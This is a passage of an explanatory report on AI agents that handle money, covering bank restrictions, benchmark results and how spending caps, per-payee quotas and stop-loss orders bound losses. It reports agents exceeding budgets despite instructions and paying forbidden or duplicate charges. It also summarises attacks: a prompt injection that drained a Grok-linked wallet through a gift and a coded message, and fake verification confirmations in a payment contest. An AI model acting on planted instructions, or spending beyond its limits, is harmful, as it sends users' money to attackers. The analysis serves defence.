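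PYMNTS reports that consumers want an agent to get permission before it completes a purchase. They may feel differently if the requests come too often. If the bank asked only about new payees and unusually large amounts, a household might get one request a month instead of three a day, and would be much more likely to read it.

### Whether a ban encourages password sharing

An agent with a customer's password can reach everything the customer can, so a ban that led more customers to share passwords could leave them worse off. This is a real risk because the October restrictions closed the safer route as well. If a bank allows outside agents only to read accounts, a customer who wants an agent to pay bills has no approved way to do so, and may hand over the password and hope the bank doesn't notice.

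People clearly want AI's help with money. PYMNTS found that 37 percent of the people it calls AI power users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances. Mills says the agents that banks detected inside accounts generally had the customer's permission and login. This shows that people share passwords with agents, but not that the restrictions made sharing more common, because some people did it before the restrictions.

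The banks answer that they also block agents that use passwords. JPMorgan refuses access when it detects one, and a Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. A bank can recognize an agent that makes no effort to hide, which may be how Schwab catches Muse so often, but it has much more trouble detecting one that runs on the customer's own computer and behaves like the customer. A ban may therefore stop agents from large, reputable companies but miss those whose developers disguise them.

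Barring outside agents could also discourage them from identifying themselves. Hong reports that Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a company identify when a personal agent is acting for a customer. Banks need that information. But if a bank turns away agents that identify themselves, developers have little reason to adopt the protocol for banking.

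The November terms may keep information from banks in another way. A customer who expects to bear any loss an agent causes has a reason not to mention the agent when reporting a theft. The bank would then investigate the wrong thing, and the flaw that allowed the theft could go unreported while it allowed others.

Budgeting apps went through something similar. For years, many of them collected customers' bank passwords because banks offered no other way to share data. Banks objected, but the apps had no practical alternative until banks and intermediaries built read-only connections. A payment connection would be riskier because it would move money. A bank could start with one that accepts only draft payments and have the customer approve each one in the bank's own app. Several executives told Mills that the industry needs to find a middle ground with agents, though for now they consider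 being too permissive too risky.

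## How often agents go wrong with money, and how badly

Each of the four views depends on a guess about how agents fail. Fixed limits matter most if a few failures are enormous. A bank that promises to repay losses needs those losses to be predictable enough to budget for. Relying on existing legal duties works best if ruinous failures are rare, because a lawsuit can take years. People who want a human to approve every transfer expect failures to be common, or so large that even a few would be unacceptable.

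The evidence is hard to compare because researchers variously measure the share of tasks that fail, the average loss and the largest loss. Suppose one agent loses $2 on each of 100 payments out of 1,000, while another loses $50,000 on a single payment out of 1,000. The first agent fails 100 times as often, so a ranking by the share of failed tasks would put it far behind the second, even though its average loss is 20 cents a payment, compared with $50 for the second.

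### The tip that emptied a wallet

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and access to trading services. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash wanted the agent to turn the money into $1 million and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave the agent's wallet 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and gave them to people who begged for money on X.

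In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traced the loss to a software crash. A tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, the agent's conversation would no longer load, and he had to start a new one. The agent's saved notes survived, but only the lost conversation recorded that the agent already owned 52 million tokens. Pash had the agent read its old messages, but it did not recover that fact before it resumed giving tokens away.

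On February 22, a stranger asked an AI agent for about $320 for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 of tokens but checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the balance for the ones it had just bought and sent them to the stranger, though nobody had hijacked it.

Estimates of the loss vary widely. The agent's public account put it at about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), while Pash said $450,000 and SolanaFloor said $441,000. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes but got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. That is about 9 percent of SolanaFloor's figure, and a better estimate of what the agent could have raised in a quick sale. Pash hadn't paid for most of the tokens, and the publicity generated so many trading fees that the wallet soon held more than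 $300,000. A family whose agent gave away its savings could not expect either advantage.

A hard limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped the mistake, whether the wallet valued the tokens at $441,000 or $40,000, and would still have let the usual tips through. Pash put a fixed sum in a separate wallet, but that didn't cap the loss because strangers could add funds to the wallet. A list of approved payees would have defeated the purpose, since the agent was supposed to tip strangers. If Pash had needed to approve transfers above $500, he would probably have caught this one, as long as the request showed the amount in dollars. Better memory would have prevented this error but not one with a different cause.

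### The hijacked wallet

On May 4, 2026, an attacker took about 3 billion tokens from a wallet that a service called Bankr had set up automatically for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database lists the case. The attacker first sent the wallet a gift that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a coded message to make Grok authorize the payment, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

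Bankr said that about 80 percent of the money came back and that the rest was in dispute. Since nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer, whoever held the tokens must have agreed to return them. A cap on transfers would have limited this loss too, as would a rule that only the wallet's owner could expand its powers.

These cases show that an agent can lose a six-figure sum in one step, by accident or through an attack. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because nobody knows how many wallets agents control, and people are much more likely to report a large loss than a small one. Both cases also involved cryptocurrency wallets, where no bank could hold an unusual payment.

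### How many tasks fail

The most recent test, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), covers ordinary mistakes as well as dishonest sellers. It gave 12 models 80 tasks each, in which an agent had to buy data from simulated sellers and use it in a financial calculation. The payments were real but tiny. Of the 960 runs, 175 (18 percent) failed, and 119 included a payment or budget error.

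Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error, while GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model to run, completed only 45 percent. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Agents also paid more than the seller's listed price in 60 of 343 cases. Ordinary fraud checks tend to miss such overcharging. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that a genuine seller charging 30 percent above its own list price passes every identity check, and six of the 20 kinds of fraud it covers work this way.

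An agent that fails a task may still spend less money than one that passes. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a tenth of a cent for a filing it had already bought, and failed after spending 1.3 cents in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the repeat charge, bought the filing from another seller for one cent, and passed after spending 2.2 cents in total.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that the models waste between $21 and $71 of every $100 spent. This estimate covers more than money lost to bad payments. It includes the cost of running the model, the full cost of every failed payment task, and a share of the cost of imperfect answers to separate research questions. For Claude Fable 5.2, $19.60 of the $21 came from the research answers.

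A perfect score on 80 tasks leaves a lot of uncertainty about an agent's error rate. An agent that made payment errors on 3.7 percent of such tasks would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 80 without one. At that rate, a household that gave it 1,000 similar tasks a year would see about 37 payment errors a year on average.

Deliberate attacks on a simulated bank succeeded much less often. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) held a public contest with cash prizes for tricking a payment agent, then replayed 4,371 of the contestants' attacks against 14 models. Where the bank's rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, agents paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about one in 550, and five of the models never did. When conventional software checked each transfer first, there were no forbidden payments in 69,297 trials. Uchibeke's company develops checks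 of this kind, but it has released the data for others to examine.

The one-in-550 figure is a poor guide to what a determined thief could do. One contestant's session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, and most successful attacks used a fake confirmation that the bank had already verified the recipient. Contestants were also competing for modest prizes, while a thief trying to empty real accounts would have more reason to keep looking for a weakness. The study counted forbidden payments but not their amounts, so it cannot show how large the losses would have been.

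Trading agents are easier to mislead with false market information than with planted commands. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), attacks using false market information succeeded in 62 percent of 3,750 runs, compared with 14 percent of 3,000 runs for planted commands. This makes sense because an agent can ignore orders from strangers but has to read the news to do its job. Resisting planted commands in tests is therefore poor evidence that an agent can trade safely. These percentages measure how often attacks work, not the size of the loss, which depends on how much the agent trades and how far the price moves.

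In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping agent that used Google's AP2 payment protocol and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, planted text changed how the agent ranked products, and a direct attack exposed another customer's data in 20 percent of cases. AP2's signatures can prove that a customer allowed a $200 purchase, but not that the agent chose the product without being manipulated.

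Agents can also exceed a budget when no one is attacking them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with each other over 50 products at five budget levels. Some buyers went over budget despite instructions to reject any such deal, and some paid more than the retail price. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and o3, are now old. But the products came from a set that included cars and real estate, where even a small overrun is expensive.

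### Average losses and ruin

Longer simulations come closer to measuring the size of losses, because the agent manages a pool of money that can run out. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on a simulated season of English football, five times each. All five lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 89.6 percent for Kimi K2.5. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost everything.

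The average can be a poor guide to a single run. One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs gained 34 percent and another lost the whole balance. GPT-5.4 lost about 8 percent on average but 33 percent in its worst run. Even a competent agent could be expected to lose some money, because the bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5 percent and the agents had to bet at least once every match day. They could have limited their losses by betting pennies, as GPT-5.4 did in one run after it found that it couldn't beat the market.

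Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct formula for keeping its bets small, but its betting code never used the formula. The run ended with an accidental bet of 98 percent of the remaining money, about £114,000 when scaled to a starting balance of £100,000 per agent. The formula could not work as a hard limit because the agent itself had to apply it.

Horse racing gave similar results with newer models. Across 145 runs in *JockeyBench* (2026), each of 29 setups, including one with GPT-6 Astra, lost money on average. In a smaller set of runs, bets on which horse would win lost 21.3 percent of the money staked. A standard bet-sizing formula, applied to the agents' own estimates of their chances, would have staked more than 1 percent of the available money on 96 percent of the bets. Agents that lose money while their estimates call for larger bets are overconfident, which is dangerous if they also control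 bet size.

Running a business gives an agent more ways to fail. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 100,000 yuan each to run online shops for a simulated year, and repeated the year five times. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. A high average can hide such failures. GPT-5.5 finished with about 702,000 yuan on average, seven times what it started with, but it went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17, before any sales revenue had arrived.

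About a quarter of the suppliers in the simulation were fraudulent. The models sent them between 0.12 percent (Claude Opus 4.7) and 20.11 percent (Qwen3.5-Plus) of their purchasing money. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of any model, even though it sent fraudulent suppliers about 50 times as much money as Qwen3.5-Plus did. The share it sent them was slightly smaller than Qwen3.5-Plus's, but it ran a much bigger business.

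Much of this fraud consisted of faulty goods and short deliveries, and agents often bought from the same suppliers again. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. No message identified the supplier of a bad batch, so the agent had to work that out from its own records. A household could lose money in the same way, through small overcharges that no single alert would make obvious.

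### Whether newer models fail less

Newer models fail less often in most direct comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment errors in the tests by Chen and colleagues, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, made them on 5 percent of tasks. The shop simulation covers more generations, but none of its models is among the strongest available in December 2026. The table shows results from Fan and colleagues, with the older models first in each family.

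| Model | Bankrupt runs out of five | Largest fall in assets, as a share of their peak | Purchasing money sent to fraudulent suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 59% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 19% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 59% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 28% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4 | 98% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 | 58% | 10.7% |
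| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 43% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0 | 24% | 6.1% |

In all three families, bankruptcies disappeared after the oldest model, and the largest fall shrank with each release. Progress against fraud was less steady. The fraud figures are rough, because for 15 of the 18 models they varied between runs by more than their average. Fan and most of the other researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the pattern also holds for its competitors' models.

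Recent models still differ widely in how reliably they handle payments, so customers can't infer much from knowing that an agent uses "the latest AI." GPT-6 Luna made payment errors on 32.5 percent of tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, from the same generation, made none. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid twice every time. More expensive models aren't always more reliable either. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 26 cents a task and made no payment errors, while Sonnet 5.5 cost 44 cents and made them on 15 percent of tasks.

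It is less clear whether the remaining failures are smaller. The worst falls in the shop simulation shrank as a share of assets, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful model, had the largest fall in yuan because it had the most to lose. If people trust better agents with more money, the largest losses could grow even as failures become rarer.

The size of a loss can also have little to do with how bad the mistake was. Sonnet lost a tenth of a cent by paying twice for the same filing because it failed to act on its own purchase history. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens because it didn't check what it already owned. The mistakes are quite similar, but Sonnet faced only a tiny charge, while Lobstar Wilde could send its whole balance to a stranger.

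### What live accounts could reveal

The biggest gap is in data on losses in real customers' accounts. The Information reported in July 2026 that Robinhood's customers were mostly using their agent accounts for experiments, and that it was probably too early for trading firms to judge how well the agents traded. The report gave no figures for losses. Robinhood has since published the number of accounts and how often agents use its tools, but neither figure shows how many customers lost money through an agent's mistake, or how much the worst-hit customer lost.

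Firms may have little reason to collect those figures, because a broker that doesn't repay customers for an agent's bad trades has no claims to count. Finder reviewed the terms of five platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects US brokerage customers, won't have the figures either, because it covers assets missing when a broker fails, not bad trades at a solvent one.

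Laboratory tests are too small to measure how often rare disasters happen. If the chance of disaster on each payment is *p*, the chance of no disasters in *n* independent payments is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester needs about 3/*p* payments without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the true risk is no higher than *p*.

The household with 1,000 payments a year and a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of ruin faces a risk of about one in 10 million per payment. Confirming that the risk is no higher would take about 30 million payments without a disaster. Uchibeke's study, by far the largest of these tests, included 225,964 completed trials. A large bank or card network could eventually observe 30 million payments by agents, but it would have to record which payments came from agents and start counting again whenever a new model changed how the agents behaved.

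## What a spending cap can and cannot bound

The most an agent could spend under a given limit can be calculated by assuming it makes every harmful payment the limit allows.

### Repeated payments

Suppose an agent can spend at most *c* dollars on each payment, makes *r* payments a minute and runs for *T* minutes before someone stops it. Its exposure, the most it could spend in that time, is

*c × r × T*.

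If each payment is capped at $50 and an agent makes ten payments a minute, a fault that nobody notices for an hour can lose $30,000. If the fault starts at midnight and the customer wakes at eight, it can lose $240,000, or the account balance if that is smaller. The bank sets the cap and can also restrict the payment rate, but how long the fault runs depends on when somebody looks. Even professionals can be too slow to stop a fault. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million to faulty software in about 45 minutes in 2012.

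A cumulative cap of $500 stops the $50 payments after the tenth, one minute after they begin, even if the customer is asleep. A cap on the number of payments also works if each payment has a limit too, since ten payments of at most $50 can't exceed $500. Card issuers can already set both kinds of cap, according to *Velocity controls*, a guide to card settings from the US bank Cross River.

Retry loops are a familiar way for agents to overspend on AI services. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports of agents that overran a budget or had none, including 63 confirmed incidents. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports, although two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately. These agents were spending on computing rather than shopping, but software that repeats a request to an AI model can repeat a payment in the same way.

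Pausing an agent doesn't necessarily end the exposure. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, but the payment may still be in a queue and go through minutes later, or it may already have gone through and only the reply was lost. So *T* runs until every payment the agent has sent is either complete or permanently cancelled. An operator who counts only the payments completed by the time of the pause could underestimate the loss.

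### How a cumulative cap can leak

If a cumulative cap resets each period, the customer can lose the full amount again after every reset. A cap of $500 a day allows losses of $15,000 over 30 days if nobody notices the problem. A lifetime cap of $500 limits the loss to $500, but the customer has to renew it once it is used up.

The time at which a limit resets also matters. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a guide for businesses that issue cards through the payments company, explains that daily limits reset at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. An agent with a $500 daily limit could spend $500 at 6:59 p.m. and another $500 at 7:01 p.m. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, would block the second $500.

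A card issuer can also be slow to add up spending, and Stripe warns of a delay of up to 30 seconds. At ten $50 payments a minute, five more payments could go through in that time, so a $500 cap might allow $750. At ten payments a second, the agent could spend $15,000 before the total updated. The exposure formula still applies, with the delay in place of *T*. Tips and fees that arrive later can also push the total over the limit.

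The delay matters less if the firm sets money aside before each payment, but the software has to do this correctly. Khan tested sub-agents that spent from a shared budget at the same time. They overspent in all 30 runs where the software let them check the balance at once, and in none of the 30 runs where it made them take turns.

When an agent has two spending limits, either the stricter or the looser one may apply, depending on the system. If a Stripe card has limits of $100 and $50 per payment, the $50 limit applies. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies allows it. If a customer writes an everyday policy with a $100 limit and an emergency policy with a $1,000 limit, the agent can spend $1,000 on a payment that both policies cover, even though the customer may expect the $100 limit to apply. AESP requires a person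 to authorize any change that gives an agent more power, but this helps only if that person understands how the policies combine.

Finally, a cap works only while it is switched on. Equals Money, a payments company, discovered that from January 8, 2026, suspending a card had deactivated its spending limits. A customer who suspended a card as a precaution and later reactivated it might have had less protection than before. The company fixed the fault and began checking whether any payments had exceeded the limits.

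### Splitting payments

An agent can get past an approval threshold by making a series of smaller payments, as with the $900 payment split into nine. This can happen whether or not an attacker is involved.

*SoK*, the survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes this as a general weakness in how software authorizes payments. A series of individually valid payments can break the intended spending limit through repetition, splitting or timing. Agents working together can also divide the payments so that each agent stays within its own limit. The survey applies this criticism to every type of spending policy it covers, although one type includes cumulative caps. The criticism is strong against checking payments one at a time, but a cumulative cap on the whole account would block the series when the total reached the limit.

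But the cap must cover every route to the money. If a customer sets a cap of $500 per payee and the agent can pay 20 payees, the exposure is $10,000. Twenty cards with $500 each create the same exposure. Stripe lets a business set one limit across all of a cardholder's cards, and a replacement card doesn't come with a new allowance. Budget inheritance similarly applies a shared limit to sub-agents.

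Firms could instead try to detect splitting, but this is much less reliable than adding up the payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* tested a set of fraud detectors on simulated payments, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 6.5 percent of honest sessions. The detectors caught 90 percent of cases where an agent exceeded its limit, but only 53 percent of those where it split a payment. They caught 11 percent of cases of unusually rapid payments, and none where the agent kept changing payees. These figures are rough because each comes from only about 30 cases. The researchers work for Gordon AI and built the detectors themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

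Human review is too expensive to close this gap when payments are tiny. The median payment in the data behind that test was seven-tenths of a cent, and the researchers calculated that one human review would cost 143 times as much. A cumulative cap limits total spending without anyone having to work out whether the agent meant to split a payment.

### Four payments and one permitted change

A cap on total spending limits how much money leaves the account, but the money can still go to the wrong people. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which every payment has the right amount and a valid signature, and the payer has approved every recipient in advance.

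A business has an agent make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. For each payment, the business approves the usual recipient and one alternative, in case the recipient's bank details change, but it allows at most one switch to an alternative in the whole batch. That gives five approved plans, one with all the usual recipients and four that each send a different payment to its alternative.

The payer then decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The correct plan sends 12 units to the alternative recipient and 4 to each of the other three usual recipients. But an attacker has taken control of the agent, and the payments fall due before the payment service can verify which plan the payer chose.

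Suppose the service caps the total that can go to alternative recipients. The cap must be at least 12 to allow the payer's own plan. The attacker sends 12 units to the old recipient of the large payment and 4 to the alternative recipient of each of the three small payments. The alternatives receive a total of 12 units, which is within the cap, and the batch still comes to 24, but every unit has gone to the wrong recipient.

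Suppose the service replaces the amount cap with a quota of one payment to an alternative recipient. The attacker can still send the 12 units to the old recipient but can misdirect only one of the small payments, so at most 16 units can go to the wrong recipients.

No other rule can reduce the 16 without blocking a plan the payer might have chosen. The attacker's batch is the same as the approved plan in which the payer changes the recipient of one small payment and leaves the large one alone. The service would have to carry out that batch if the payer had chosen it, and it can't tell whether the payer or the attacker did, so it has to carry it out in both cases.

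The general result relies on several assumptions:

- The payer has approved every plan with up to *q* changes, and the service must complete whichever one the payer chooses.
- The attacker can pick, reorder, repeat or leave out approved payments, but can't forge a signature or alter the service's records.
- All the payments go through one trusted system, which makes each approved payment at most once.
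- The payments are due before that system can verify the chosen plan, and the attacker can submit any approved plan under the same conditions as the real one.
- No person steps in to approve or select payments during that time.

Let *a*ᵢ be the amount of payment *i* to its usual recipient and *b*ᵢ the amount to its alternative. Zheng and colleagues prove that a quota of *q* changes achieves the smallest possible worst case, which is

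*D* = max ( Σ *a*ᵢ + Σ *b*ⱼ ).

The first sum covers payments whose recipients should have changed but didn't, and the second covers payments whose recipients changed but shouldn't have. Each sum can include at most *q* payments, and no payment can be in both. In the example, *q* is 1, the first sum is 12 and the second is 4.

If a payment's amount doesn't depend on the recipient, *D* is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments, or of all of them if there are fewer than 2*q*. The amount cap allows *H* + *K*, where *H* is the sum of the *q* largest payments and *K* is the largest total that some of the other payments can reach without exceeding *H*. In the example, both are 12. This formula also assumes that the attacker has time to make any mixture of the approved payments, including mixtures that match no approved plan.

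The quota is never worse than the amount cap, but the two are sometimes equally good. If all four payments were 6 units, the cap on alternatives would be 6 and allow only one of them, as the quota does. They are also equally good when the payer allows changes to at least half the payments.

### Verifying the plan in time

The service can remove the risk by verifying the payer's final choice before it pays, because it then no longer has to treat every approved plan as equally likely to be right. If the payer signs that choice and the service checks the signature, it will reject the old 12-unit recipient. The agent can still submit the wrong batch, but none of the wrong payments will go through.

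The service must refuse to pay without this signature, or the attacker will leave it out. If the payer can change the plan more than once, the service also needs evidence that it has the latest version, because a genuine signature on an earlier plan would still pass the check.

When only some payments can wait for verification, the risk is limited to the ones that can't. If two of the 4-unit payments are due immediately and the other two can wait, the worst case falls from 16 units to 8. A business could reduce its exposure a good deal by scheduling its largest payments last.

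Old instructions sometimes still take effect after a correction. Zheng and colleagues cite a case that involved no AI agent but had the same timing problem. A state audit of the City University of New York found a duplicate payment of $544. Somebody cashed the original check before the university had stopped it, and the university never recovered the money.

### How much the quota saves

In the 12, 4, 4 and 4 example, the quota cuts the worst case by a third. Zheng and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible reduction for any set of four payments with one permitted change.

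The gains were smaller when payments varied more. The researchers took amounts from IBM's simulated banking data and grouped them in batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could change recipient. Compared with the tightest amount cap that still allowed every approved plan, the quota reduced the total worst-case sum of wrong payments by 16.23 to 16.88 percent. On a second, smaller set of amounts, the reduction was 10.12 to 12.52 percent.

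The gain was very small in some settings. When the researchers kept the original payment sequences from the second set and allowed one change, the reduction was 2.69 percent, and 474 of the 760 sequences showed no improvement. In batches of 64 simulated payments with one permitted change, the reduction was 1.32 percent. The researchers also invented the recipients and the permitted changes, so these figures don't show how much real money a business would save.

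Three of the four researchers work for FluxA, a payments company that may benefit if businesses adopt such controls. But anyone can check the proof, and the researchers acknowledge that an ordinary count limit works just as well if set up correctly. They haven't tested the quota with AP2, whose restrictions on overlapping mandates may already prevent the problem.

A household could apply the same idea by limiting how often an agent pays someone new. Suppose an agent may spend $500 a week, and the family expects to pay at most one new payee a week, and no more than $100. With only the weekly cap, a hijacker could send all $500 to new accounts. If the bank also allowed only one payment of up to $100 to a new payee each week, the hijacker could get $100. Limiting only the number of new payees would be much weaker, since one payment could take the full $500.

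### The most each kind of trade can lose

A payment cap limits losses from theft because the amount spent is the amount lost. Even in shopping, though, a purchase can commit the user to later payments. An agent that signs a two-year contract at $40 a month stays within a $50 monthly cap but commits its user to paying $960. In a brokerage account, the amount spent is an even less reliable measure of the amount lost.

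A customer who buys $1,000 of shares has spent the money but hasn't lost it, and may never lose any. A cap on purchases can't prevent losses on shares the customer already owns. Someone who bought $50,000 of shares last year can lose thousands today without spending anything.

The most a customer can lose depends on the type of trade. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts explains that customers must pay the full price of any shares they buy in a cash account. Since a share price can't fall below zero, they can't lose more than they paid.

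A customer who uses a margin loan can lose more than they put in. In an SEC example, an investor who put up $25 loses all of it and owes the broker another $10 plus interest. Suppose a customer puts up $1,000 and borrows another $1,000 to buy $2,000 of shares. If the shares fall by 70 percent, they are worth $600. The customer still owes $400 after selling them, so the total loss is $1,400 plus interest. The broker may sell the shares earlier without asking, which usually limits the debt, but it can only sell at a price someone is offering.

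An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a certain date. The buyer pays a fee called a premium and, according to the bank Barclays, can lose at most that premium. If an agent spends $300 on an option, the loss is limited to $300, although losing all of it is quite common because an option that isn't worth using by its final date is worth nothing. But brokers normally exercise an option automatically if it has value on that date, so a $300 option could lead to a $5,000 purchase of shares unless somebody sells the option first.

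Selling options is far more dangerous. Someone who sells a call option promises to supply shares at the strike price, however high the market price goes. Barclays describes the risk as unlimited if the seller doesn't already own the shares. Short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less, also has no maximum loss, according to Charles Schwab's *Basic Call and Put Options Strategies*.

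The table compares six trades, ignoring fees. Each option contract covers 100 shares.

| Trade | Money at the start | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 20 shares at $50 with cash | Pays $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Buy 40 shares at $50, half with borrowed money | Pays $1,000 | $2,000 plus interest |
| Buy an option for $300 and sell or abandon it | Pays $300 | $300 |
| Sell a put option with a $50 strike price for $200 | Receives $200 | $4,800 |
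| Sell a call option for $200 without owning the shares | Receives $200 | No maximum |
| Sell 20 borrowed shares at $50 | Receives $1,000 | No maximum |

In the last three trades, the customer receives money at the start. A broker that capped only purchases would count none of them toward the limit, even though two of them have no maximum loss. The seller of the put option promises to buy 100 shares for $50 each, so if the shares become worthless, the seller loses $4,800 ($5,000 less the $200 premium). If the broker makes the customer set aside the full $5,000 beforehand, the loss can't exceed the money in the account.

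A separate account is therefore a reliable loss cap only if the broker also restricts what the agent can trade. According to Finder, Robinhood's agents can now trade options and cryptocurrency as well as shares. They can't transfer cryptocurrency out of the account, so they couldn't repeat Lobstar Wilde's mistake of giving a fortune to a stranger. They also can't place a single order that combines several options. That rules out some complicated strategies, but also some safer ones that limit the loss on one option by buying another.

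Frequent trading makes a spending cap harder to define. Finder reports that Robinhood's agent accounts have generated more than $1.6 billion in trades. The accounts held just over $250 million in October, so agents had traded roughly six dollars for every dollar held. If a broker counts every purchase toward a cap, an agent that spends its full $1,000 on stock and sells it again ten times will use up $10,000 of its limit, even if it loses no money. A strict cap counted this way would block ordinary trading.

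If the broker subtracts sales from purchases when applying the cap, an agent can trade all day without reaching it. Suppose an agent with $1,000 repeatedly puts all its money into a thinly traded share and then sells it, losing 0.5 percent each round to the gap between the buying and selling prices. After 100 rounds, it has about $606 left, even if the share's market price never moved. A limit on the number of trades would be a better defense against this kind of loss.

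### When a stop-loss order fails

Many investors try to cap their losses with a stop-loss order, an instruction to the broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. An agent could place one after every purchase. This often works when prices move gradually, but when they drop suddenly, the loss can be much larger than the investor intended.

This is because the order sets the price that triggers a sale, not the price the customer gets. When the share reaches the stop price, the order becomes a market order, which the broker must carry out promptly at the best price reasonably available. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns in *Stop Orders* that a customer with a $50 stop price may get significantly less than $50 if the market is moving fast.

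Suppose an agent buys 100 shares of a drug company at $55 and sets a stop price of $50. The customer expects to lose no more than $500. The shares close at $54, the company announces overnight that a drug trial has failed, and the first trade the next morning is at $30. That trade triggers the order, the broker sells at about $30, and the customer loses about $2,500. The broker has done nothing wrong, because nobody was willing to pay $50 after the news came out.

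A stop-limit order adds a minimum selling price. If the customer sets it at $48, the broker won't sell at $30. But it also won't sell unless the price recovers to $48, so the customer keeps the shares, which may fall to $10. The customer can insist on a minimum price or a quick sale, but can't be sure of getting both.

A brief fall can also trigger a stop order just before the price recovers. If the drug company's shares dip to $45 for a few minutes and then return to $54, the customer may have sold near the bottom. FINRA adds that stop orders can deepen a fall by adding sellers while prices are already dropping. This effect could be much stronger if thousands of customers used the same agent and it chose similar stop prices for them all. The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and BATS all stopped accepting stop orders because of such risks, although brokers may still offer them.

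FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-19* lists what brokers should tell customers about stop orders, including that the stop price isn't guaranteed. If an agent places the order, it may receive the warning instead of the customer, who may then believe that the agent has capped the loss.

The same problem affects a rule that stops an agent from trading once its account has lost, say, $500. The rule prevents new mistakes, but the shares the agent already owns can keep falling. If the broker sells them to prevent further losses, it has to accept the market price.

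A put option can provide a firmer limit because someone else has promised to buy the shares. If the customer in the drug company example had paid $2 a share for the right to sell at $50, they could have lost at most $7 a share, or $700 in total, while the option lasted. That is much less than $2,500, but the protection costs $200 and ends when the option expires.

For most customers, it is simpler to give the agent only what they can afford to lose and let it buy only shares. A customer who would accept a small chance of losing more than $500 could plan for a large fall rather than a total loss, for example by holding $830 in shares, which would lose about $500 if the price fell by 60 percent. This relies on a guess about how far the price could fall.

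## Whether required limits hold: trading controls since 2010

Since 2011, US law has required stockbrokers to put automatic limits on the orders they send to exchanges. Most of the software behind those orders is simpler than an AI agent, but it fails in some of the same ways, such as repeating an order hundreds of times or acting on a mistyped number. Brokers' record shows what happens when firms have to set limits, connect them to the flow of orders and keep them working for years.

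### Orders that nobody checked

Only members can trade directly on a US stock exchange. Before the rule, a member broker could let a hedge fund or trading firm send orders under the broker's exchange identification code. In the riskiest arrangement, called "naked" access, the customer's orders went straight to the exchange without any check by the broker. The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code but might not know what the trades were. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

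When the SEC (2010) adopted the market access rule, it gave an example of how much a faulty trading program could order. Trading programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a faulty one kept ordering 300 shares at $20 and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The example applies the exposure formula for a runaway agent to a much faster program. The agency also cited May 6, 2010, when US markets fell more than 5 percent in minutes and soon recovered, as a sign of how quickly an error could spread.

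Nearly everyone who commented on the proposal supported its aim. They disagreed mainly about who should run the checks and how much freedom brokers should have in designing them.

### What the market access rule requires

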